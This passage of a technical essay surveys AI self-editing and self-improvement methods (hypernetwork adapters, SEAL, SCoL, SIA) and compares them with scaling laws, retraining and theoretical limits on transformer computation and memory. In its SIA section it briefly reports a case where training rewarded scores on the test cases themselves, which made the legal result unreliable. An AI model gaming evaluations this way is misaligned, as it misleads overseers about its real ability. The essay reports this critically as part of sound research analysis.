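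Combining many documents is harder because each adapter takes up space and may interfere with the others. *Latent Merger* (2026) addresses this by combining the hypernetwork's internal codes for several adapters and decoding the result into one adapter of limited rank.

### Generating a new adapter after each failure

A hypernetwork can also be part of a loop of attempts and feedback. In *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempts a task, such as placing a clean tomato in a microwave in a simulated house. If it fails, a supervising model, which may be the agent itself, writes down what went wrong. The hypernetwork turns that feedback into an adapter, and the agent tries again.

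Wen and colleagues report success rates with Qwen3-4B that were 8.7% higher than with GRPO, a standard RL method, on these household tasks and 4.8% higher on simulated shopping. The leads over Reflexion, which puts the feedback in the prompt, were 13.9% and 18.2%, respectively. If the GRPO-trained agent had only one attempt per task, some of the lead over GRPO would come from the retries.

The hypernetwork's weights don't change during the loop. Each new adapter replaces the previous one, and the only record of earlier failures is a short queue of written feedback that drops its oldest entries. The agent can therefore correct itself over a few attempts, but it doesn't get better at turning feedback into weights. Wen and colleagues also merged adapters from separate tasks into a lasting adapter and report that this adapter helped on new tasks.

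### Models that write their own training data

A language model can also control its own fine-tuning. In Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, the model writes the training text and, for some tasks, chooses the training settings. Their method, SEAL, works as follows for a passage of new information:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications.
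2. A short LoRA run trains a copy of the model on that text.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. After several attempts on each of 50 passages, further fine-tuning teaches the model to write self-edits like the most successful ones.

Gradient descent still computes the new weights, unlike in *Self-WSP*, where the model proposes the changes directly. Zweiger and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. They trained it on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

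| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model could already understand these passages when they were in its prompt, but fine-tuning it on the passages alone barely helped. SEAL taught it to restate them in a form it could learn from through fine-tuning, so it gained new information to use with an existing skill.

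A better instruction could raise accuracy as much as SEAL's training did. Asking the untrained model to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4%, more than SEAL reached when the model was asked for implications. Training then improved the results for most instructions, but the gains usually soon stopped.

| Instruction for the self-edit | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
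|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Write questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

For three of the five instructions, the second round added less than one point or lowered the score. Zweiger and colleagues ran more than two rounds with the list of implications and found diminishing returns there too.

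SEAL was also tested on ARC puzzles, in which a model must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. Llama-3.2-1B chose how to vary the examples and which learning rate and number of training passes to use. Fine-tuning with its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it was trained to make these choices and none without fine-tuning. But the test had only eight puzzles, selected because this small model could solve them with suitable settings, and settings designed by people solved all eight.

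The method takes a lot of compute because each self-edit requires its own fine-tuning run and test. One round on 50 passages took 750 fine-tuning runs and about six hours on two H100 graphics processors.

### Forgetting over successive updates

Most of SEAL's tests used a fresh copy of the model for each passage or trained on all passages at once. When Zweiger and colleagues applied eight updates in a row, the model gradually forgot earlier passages but did not collapse completely. *STABLE* (2025) measures how much each proposed edit would disturb the model, then rejects or weakens the harmful ones.

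In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried a longer sequence of 100 SQuAD passages. In their method, SCoL, the model chooses up to 10 of its 28 layers to update for each passage. The model's reward rises when it learns the new passage and falls when it forgets earlier ones.

| Method | Questions on the latest passage | Questions on earlier passages, after all 100 |
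|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL applied repeatedly | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL, no penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always updating the last 10 layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

SCoL did much better than SEAL, but its model still answered only 20.5% of the questions at the end, while the unedited model answered 28.2% without having studied the passages. Choosing layers for each passage helped the model learn new material, but it protected old material barely better than always using the last ten layers.

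Wang and colleagues had more success with single long documents, which they fed to the model in pieces. SCoL scored 42.3% on questions about the shorter documents, compared with 38.0% when the whole document was in the prompt. That test used only 40 documents.

### Letting the model design its own method

In SEAL's passage experiments, people choose the instructions that tell the model what kind of text to write. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, let Qwen3-8B design these instructions and choose the training settings. In one version, they also gave it an archive of the best and worst instructions so far, which began with four from SEAL. The table gives accuracy on 200 test passages, beginning with the accuracy before any training.

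| Rounds of training | SEAL's "implications" | SEAL's "rewrite" | Own instructions | Own instructions with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

The best result came from a human instruction before any training. With the archive, the model first chose a learning rate so high that it damaged the edited copy. It recovered within two rounds and then declined. Its instructions also became nearly identical, with similarity rising from 0.81 to 0.98. They settled on a mixture of the two best human instructions in the archive, and none of the model's proposals displaced those two.

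Cheong and colleagues suggest that repeated training on similar text narrowed the model's ideas, and that the system may need an explicit reward for novelty. They may also have worsened the decline by reusing settings tuned for an older model and by leaving the original passage out of the training text, which left nothing to correct errors in the model's rewrites. A better design might still sustain improvement for longer, but the results show that giving a model more control doesn't automatically do so.

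### Choosing between new code and new weights

In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) have a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decide how to improve an agent built on gpt-oss-120b. It can either rewrite the agent's prompts and surrounding code or choose an RL method to train a LoRA. In all three tasks, it began with the code and switched to training the weights when progress stalled.

| Task | Start | Best with code changes | Best with code and weight changes |
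|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Speeding up a graphics-processor program (higher is faster) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (1 is perfect) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The legal result is unreliable as a measure of general skill because training rewarded the model for how well its classification programs scored on the test cases themselves. The improvement on the gene data came from two added operations that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative ones. A person could have added these to the code without training any weights.

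The graphics-processor result is stronger. Training reduced the program's running time from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds, below the previous best of 1,161. Hebbar and colleagues say the weights learned design patterns that the original model never produced. To show that this was a new ability, they would also need to give the original model as many attempts as the training used.

Both kinds of change are meant to raise the same automatic score. Hebbar and colleagues warn that the combined system may therefore do well on that score but break down when either the code or the model changes.

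## Why have the largest gains come from scale and retraining?

When language models repeatedly updated themselves, most of the gain came in the first round or two. Pretraining has kept producing gains for much longer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in the amount of pretraining.

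Training with more data and computing power improves a model's predictions about nearly every kind of text, whereas an edit contains only what its author knew or could find by searching. Since late 2024, many large gains have come from further training of existing models rather than from training new ones.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for scale is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton claims that, in the long run, general methods that can use ever more computation far outperform methods that build in human knowledge.

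The first example in Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is chess. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. About 20 years later, search and learning from self-play made hand-built knowledge of Go unnecessary. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Vision researchers once designed detectors for edges and simple solid shapes, but modern networks learn what to look for from images and keep only a few built-in assumptions.

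Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computing. If the amount of computing is fixed, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system, and it helps at first. But over a slightly longer period, far more computing becomes available. Search and learning can use it, while the built-in knowledge stops helping and makes the system harder to scale.

Hand-written weights seem less promising than scale and retraining. An AI agent wrote multiplication circuits into two small language models, and they worked almost immediately, even on problems far longer than the practice examples. But such a circuit contains only a procedure that people discovered long ago, and running it on a thousand times more hardware would not enable it to do anything else. Sutton wants AI systems to contain methods for making discoveries rather than the discoveries themselves.

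### How loss falls with size and data

Sutton gives no numbers, but scaling laws provide some for language models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the results with the formula

*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

- *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token after training.
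- *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A* and *α* set how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and *B* and *β* do the same for its limited data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the original fit and re-estimated the constants as *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *β* = 0.3658. These values let us calculate how loss changes when a model with a billion weights and 20 billion training tokens grows.

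| Weights | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.333 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

Increasing both the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*, tenfold lowers the loss from 2.530 to 2.131. This reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token from the equivalent of about 12.6 equally likely choices to about 8.4. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so this step requires 100 times as much computing. The next hundredfold increase in computing lowers the loss by only 0.176.

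Size and data have to grow together. Even with unlimited weights, a model trained on 20 billion tokens would have a loss of 2.173, worse than the model with 10 billion weights and 200 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on four times as much data as Gopher, which has 280 billion. Training each model took the same amount of computing, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks.

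The formula's constants are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues had to reconstruct 240 results from the colours in a published graph, and the standard error of *B* is more than half its value. There may also be a better formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different law, and in its tests on one large dataset, the new law's errors in predicting larger models were about a third as large. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes the method behind the older formula as widely used, though its subtitle refers to "challenges in scaling law estimation".

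Such a law is useful to a laboratory because it predicts roughly how much a larger training run will lower the loss. It covers only ordinary training, so it can't rule out an edit that would lower the loss with less compute. It also predicts only loss, and a given drop in loss doesn't translate into a fixed number of extra points on a mathematics test.

### Measuring other improvements in computing

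A better method can have the same effect as a larger training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured this with the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computing *C* performs as well with an improvement as an ordinary model trained with *C′*, then

*compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C*

Some methods improve a model after pretraining, such as adding a trained checker that picks the best of 100 proposed solutions. With a checker, a model with 6 billion weights did better on a mathematics benchmark than a model with 175 billion weights did without one, though the larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing to train. On this benchmark, the checker therefore improved the smaller model by more than a 26-fold increase in training computing would have.

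| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Trained checker for 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
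| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

The figures show that changes to a finished model that take little compute can greatly improve its performance on a particular task, although none of the five categories studied is direct weight editing. A single figure can also be misleading. The gain of 3,900 was measured by asking people which answers they preferred, which is also what the fine-tuning had rewarded. On many other benchmarks, the same model showed little or no improvement.

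Davidson and colleagues add that a high figure may only mean that extra pretraining does little for the task. Their rough formula gives a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark for fine-tuning on cleaned papers and then voting among several answers, which they consider implausible. The edit that stopped Qwen3.5-0.8B from repeating itself might also get a very high figure on MATH-500, but the edited model would not necessarily be as capable in general as one trained with that much more computing. Most of these methods help on only a few tasks, whereas extra pretraining tends to help across many.

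### Better algorithms need scale too

Scale might matter less if better algorithms explained most of the progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that algorithmic improvements between 2012 and 2023 reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance about 22,000-fold. In the paper's model, the reduction depended little on the size of the training run.

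Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the improvements behind that number. They trained small transformers, removed newer components one at a time and measured how much more computing each version needed. Most components cut the computing needed by less than half. Together, the improvements they tested made a transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the individual gains predicts 21.7 times. Even with generous allowances for things they did not test, such as better data, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100 times.

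The missing gains appeared when they compared networks at several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as training runs got larger, from 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Projected to the training runs of 2023, all the improvements together came to 3,360-fold:

- Replacing LSTMs with transformers gave 352-fold.
- Balancing size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended gave another 3.7-fold.
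- Everything else gave 2.6-fold.

A simple formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows what an extreme form of this dependence would mean. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms, *T* the computing used for training and *C* the resulting capability:

*C = min(A, T) × T*

With *T* = 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until *T* also grows. An editor that found very good improvements on a small model might therefore see little benefit from them. It could also overlook improvements that help only in large models, as Gundlach and colleagues warn human researchers might.

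The projection is fragile because it extrapolates from small experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so estimating the gain at 2023 scale requires extending the trend more than 100,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers.

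Better data may also explain the missing progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. On a set of fairly easy benchmarks, newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

Much of the work on the models made large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and small experiments can't show that benefit, so Patel and Han don't conclude that this work mattered less. They also suspect that careful filtering of data matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Either way, a better text collection improves only the models trained on it, so it is hard to get the same gains by editing weights directly.

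### New base models or further training

Until late 2024, most language models received about 100 times as much pretraining as later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New RL methods for teaching models to reason then made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now get the same result by cutting pretraining to $20 million and keeping later training at $2 million.

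OpenAI probably used this saving for GPT-5. Every earlier GPT model took more computing to train than the one before it. GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5 but still did better on many useful tasks, including programming. Epoch suggests that OpenAI lacked the time, experimental results and training data to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5 doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate the gain from additional pretraining. GPT-4.5, with ten times the pretraining of GPT-4, did at least as well as this trend predicted. But other ways of improving models had become much cheaper. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude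 3.6 Sonnet.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI's leading models, including o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, all started from GPT-4o's pretrained weights, and that for 18 months the gains came only from further training. If so, an existing network can improve enormously without being retrained from scratch. The improvement still took a great deal of computing, and part of it came from letting the models write longer answers.

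Researchers disagree about how much RL itself contributes for the compute it uses. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that matching the gain from 100 times more computing per answer takes about 10,000 times more RL training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that this estimate rests on limited data and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast.

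Developers have since returned to training new base models. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* describes the change in April 2026. Epoch had predicted a return to larger training runs because post-training was growing too quickly to stay inexpensive. By one estimate, post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it matches pretraining in eight months, and every increase after that is a large expense.

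It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from the same month, came from pretraining and how much from RL. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the model's benchmark results a "striking leap". Outsiders have inferred different causes. *Over eight months of progress in two* includes the view that larger or better pretraining was a substantial cause, and a guess that the model took about 10²⁷ operations to train. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests instead that the leap in cybersecurity came mostly from RL on cyberattacks.

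One comparison slightly favours pretraining. According to Anthropic figures quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend on a combined index of capabilities, putting it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above the trend. If Mythos belongs to a larger class of model, as leaked information suggests, its size would explain this gap, though differences in RL could also explain it.

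Epoch AI notes that developers publish too little about the computing they use after pretraining to establish a trend, so nobody can reliably say what percentage of the industry's progress came from each stage. The record does support a rough sequence, in which pretraining drove most progress until 2024, reinforcement learning on existing models drove much of it for the next year and a half, and both have contributed since.

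This sequence supports the case for weight editing in one respect, because it shows that a finished set of weights can still be improved a lot. RL's changes can also be tiny, as the experiments with 13 trained numbers showed. But the hard part was finding the right values, which still took training.

### Can editing use the same advantages?

Sutton drew his lesson from some of the most prominent past successes of search and learning rather than from a random sample of projects. The economist Brad DeLong, who reposted the essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), asks how far the pattern extends. Exact arithmetic seems to be an exception, because hand-written circuits for it are smaller and more reliable than trained ones. Other tasks with a short, known procedure may also be exceptions.

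Scaling laws are stronger evidence than a list of examples, but they also describe only what researchers have tried. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that algorithms have mostly favoured large scale, but suggests this may be because computing was growing and researchers looked for algorithms that could use it. With a fixed amount of computing, they might have found other kinds of improvement. Existing data can't show whether they would have, because computing grew throughout the period.

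Editing can also use search and learning, which is a more direct reply to Sutton. He objects to people building in their own discoveries, and writes that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us". Evolutionary merging, random search in weight space and hypernetworks all leave the search to methods. His argument therefore applies to weights that people design by hand, but not to an automated editor that improves with more computing.

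It is still unclear whether any editing method keeps improving with more compute over a wide range. Random search needed an ensemble of model copies to match RL, and the models that updated themselves soon stopped improving. Most editing experiments report results for only one or a few computing budgets, which is too few to draw a curve and compare it with the one for training.

Gradient training also has a large practical advantage over blind search. Training performs roughly six operations for each weight and token, two to run the model and four to compute the gradient. It therefore takes about three times as much computation as running the model, and the gradient shows which way to move every weight. Finding these directions by changing one weight at a time would take 7.6 billion runs in a model with 7.6 billion weights. Random search changes all the weights together but yields only one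 score for each altered copy of the model. Editing based on an understanding of the network could do much better than blind search, though so far it has worked mainly on small networks and on faults with a specific cause.

Editing may also look weak because few people have worked on it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. By comparison, several of the most ambitious editing results come from single authors or very short projects. Neglect can make a method look worse than it is. For example, researchers long considered SGD, a simple training algorithm, inherently worse than the more popular Adam for transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found only a very small difference once SGD had the right settings.

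Companies have put more effort into scale and retraining than into editing, partly because those methods have worked before and their returns are easier to predict. The existing comparison is therefore unfair to editing, but editing might not win a fair one. A fair test would apply an editing method and a training method to copies of the same model, with equal compute and tuning, and repeat the comparison at several compute budgets on tasks that neither method has been trained or tuned on.

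## Which limits are fundamental, and which come from today's tools?

Even a fair test of editing against training would compare only today's methods. Some limits would remain however good the editor became, because they follow from how a transformer computes or from what an editor can know. Four candidates are how much a transformer can compute in one pass, how much its weights can store, where the content of an edit comes from, and how hard it is to find the right edit. The first two apply equally to retraining, so they aren't reasons to prefer it.

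### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it produces a token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, worked out what this rules out by comparing transformers with circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and checks whether the count reaches a set number. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve under two conditions:

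- The depth of the circuit, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output, stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can compute only functions in TC⁰ in one pass if it reads *n* tokens and its internal numbers have on the order of log *n* bits. This precision is fairly realistic, since log₂ of a million is about 20 and real models mostly use 16- or 32-bit numbers. The result holds because a threshold circuit of fixed depth can reproduce each part of a layer, including attention's weighted average over all the tokens, and the transformer has a fixed number of layers. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) tightened the result to a more restricted version of TC⁰. Both proofs cover every setting of the weights, so neither editing nor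 training can remove this limit.

TC⁰ still includes addition, multiplication and sorting. The standard example of a problem that probably lies outside it is composing a long list of permutations, or rearrangements. The swap puzzles that Rivadeneira Quintero's modules solved are short examples of this. If five objects start in the order ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives BCADE, but making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE. Threshold gates are best at counting, and counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to determine the final order.

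A network can compose a list of permutations in fewer steps by combining neighbours in pairs. This reduces 1,024 permutations to 512, then 256, and finally to one after ten rounds. Each doubling of the list adds one round, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the length. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of ordinary two-input gates can solve with logarithmic depth. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ circuits, whose depth is fixed, could compose lists of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class.

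The limit on permutations depends on the assumption that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Merrill and Sabharwal's other examples, including planning and solving linear equations exactly, depend on similar assumptions. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) leaves the same kind of question open for a problem about which prerequisites a student has mastered.

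The limit also applies only to long inputs. If each round of merging took two layers, a 28-layer model could do 14 rounds and combine 2¹⁴ = 16,384 permutations in one pass. The swap puzzles contain only a handful of swaps, so a module could solve them without contradicting the limit. When a language model fails at such a short puzzle, a lack of layers is probably not the reason.

Writing intermediate steps loosens the limit. If the model writes down the new order after every swap, each pass only has to apply one swap to the last order written. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their theorem doesn't cover models that read their own earlier output. In principle, such a model can carry out any step-by-step algorithm, given enough room to write. A different architecture might also avoid the limit, although Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer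 would have similar weaknesses.

### How many facts one matrix can hold exactly

When ROME or MEMIT uses a weight matrix as a memory, linear algebra limits how many pairs of keys and values it can hold exactly. Let *W* have *d* rows and *d* columns, and take *d* keys that are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. If the keys are the columns of *K* and the desired values are the columns of *V*, then *K* has an inverse, and the matrix

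*W = VK⁻¹*

returns every value exactly, because *WK = VK⁻¹K = V*. The editor can choose those *d* values freely. But any further key *q* is a weighted sum of the first *d*, which fixes its output:

*q = c₁k₁ + … + c_dk_d, so Wq = c₁v₁ + … + c_dv_d*

For example, suppose a 2-by-2 matrix maps (1, 0) to (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 3). It must then map (1, 1) to (2, 3). An editor who wants it to map (1, 1) to (5, 5) has to change at least one of the other two outputs. In a real MLP, the number of neurons sets the limit. The 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied has 4,096 neurons per layer, so one of its matrices can store at most 4,096 independent input-output pairs exactly.

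Ma and colleagues nevertheless ran up to 2 million edits, because instead of producing exact values, an edit only has to give the right token the highest score, which many slightly different vectors can do. A single neuron with *d* weights, for instance, can learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for about 2*d* random inputs, but can match arbitrary exact values for only *d*.

A rough estimate suggests that the weights had plenty of room left for these edits. If each edit specifies one answer out of about a million possibilities, it carries about 20 bits, so 2 million edits carry about 40 million bits. One MLP matrix in Mistral-7B has 4,096 × 14,336, or about 58.7 million, weights. At 2 bits per weight, it could hold about 117 million bits if nothing else were stored there. A shortage of space is therefore unlikely to explain why models collapsed after 100 or 1,000 edits.

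### How much trained weights store in practice

The figure of 2 bits comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). Allen-Zhu and Li invented people with random birth dates, universities, employers and other attributes, and trained language models from scratch on their biographies. They then calculated the minimum number of bits needed to store these facts as accurately as each model did. Models of many sizes reached about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit after 100 times.

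Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found about 3.6 bits per parameter with a different test. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token contains 11 bits of information, so a sequence contains 704. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the sequence can be encoded in 64 bits, one per token, and the model has memorised the other 640.

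Differences in the data probably explain part of the gap. A model only has to reproduce random sequences word for word, but the biographies varied in wording, and the model had to link each name to its attributes well enough to use them later. Training time may also matter. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so a model would see every sequence in a set of 40,000 about 51,000 times. But Allen-Zhu and Li suspect that longer training would not have raised their figure, and neither experiment separates the effects of data and training time.

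The number of bits stored per parameter varies with the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 for small transformers that memorised random labels. The table converts the figures into megabytes for a billion-parameter model.

| What the bits describe | Bits per parameter | Megabytes per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.78 | 98 |
| Facts from invented biographies | 2 | 250 |
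| Random token sequences | 3.6 | 450 |
| Everything that 16-bit weights can encode | 16 | 2,000 |

Only the last row gives a limit that no editor can exceed. The other rows show what gradient training achieved, and Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound on capacity because training may miss the best weights. A better editor might store more, but how much more is unknown. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised trained models' average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li compressed weights to 8 bits without losing facts, but compressing them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

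These numbers are hard to convert into amounts of real knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could store more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites another estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion weights if training passed over them 100 times.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the random-sequence test to adapters, which are closer to edits. On a small model, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained number, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Storage also depended on placement, since among adapters with about 37,000 trained numbers, one on the MLPs stored 3.06 bits per number and one on the attention matrices stored 2.03. Adapters trained on several times more data than they could hold sometimes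 stored nothing measurable.

Once Tan and colleagues let training rescale the output scores, most adapters stored 2 to 7% more data on a network with random weights than on a pretrained one. Small edits can therefore store arbitrary data without pretraining, though they may need it to improve reasoning.

### Where the content of an edit comes from

An editor can't write a fact it doesn't have. Information theory makes this precise. Let *X* be an unknown fact, *Y* the evidence available to the editor and *E* an edit computed from that evidence alone. If *I* measures how many bits one thing reveals about another, then

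*I(X; E) ≤ I(X; Y)*

Suppose a ferry's capacity is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,024, so specifying it takes 10 bits of information. An editor who learns only whether the capacity is above 512 has one of those bits and can't get the other nine through any amount of computation.

Tan and colleagues show how this affects training. They put secret numbers in the answers to some training examples, with nothing in the questions to reveal them. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. The RL method GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so had almost no chance of being rewarded for one. An eight-digit secret has 100 million possible values, so guessing it by chance would take a very long time.

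Self-play looks like a counterexample because it seems to create information from nothing. DeepMind's AlphaZero began with random weights and the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and became stronger than the best earlier programs by playing against itself, without any expert games.

A much simpler game shows what happened. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces one to three counters can win at once. A player who faces four will lose to a competent opponent, because every move leaves one to three. By the same reasoning, eight and twelve are losing positions, so the winning strategy is to leave the opponent a multiple of four. Someone who knew only the rules gains a new skill by learning this strategy, even though the rules already determined it.

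The same is true of Go. A short program could find perfect play by trying every possible game, but it would never finish in practice. The rules contain all the information a player needs, so what's missing is computation. Self-play is an efficient way to turn computation into useful weights, and an editor could do something similar, as GPT-6 Astra did with mirrored Breakout.

The information limit is therefore strict for facts about the world that don't follow from anything the editor knows. It is much weaker for games, mathematics and programs, where the editor can use known rules or a reliable checker to test whether it has succeeded. Many practical skills fall in between. Designing a drug, for example, requires both reasoning from known chemistry and results that only an experiment can supply.

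### A small edit can take a long search

A finished edit can contain very little information even when finding it takes a lot of work. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained large LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-4B with RL. They then trained TinyLoRA adapters to imitate them and rounded each TinyLoRA adapter's 3,984 numbers to one of five values. The final edits took up 3,426 to 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte each, and kept 84 to 97% of the larger adapters' performance.

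The mathematics edit takes up 7,726 bits. Zhu and colleagues trained the larger adapter it imitates for 200 steps with 512 answers each, so at one bit per answer, the rewards supplied at most 102,400 bits. Training the small adapter directly with RL for the same number of steps gave lower rewards. The larger adapter made the search easier, even though almost none of its size was needed in the end.

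The small size has another benefit, because an edit of a few thousand bits can't memorise the answers to hundreds of thousands of problems. If it does well on *m* training problems, it should also do well on new problems of the same kind. The main part of the possible shortfall in Zhu and colleagues' guarantee is roughly

*√(C ln 2 / 2m)*

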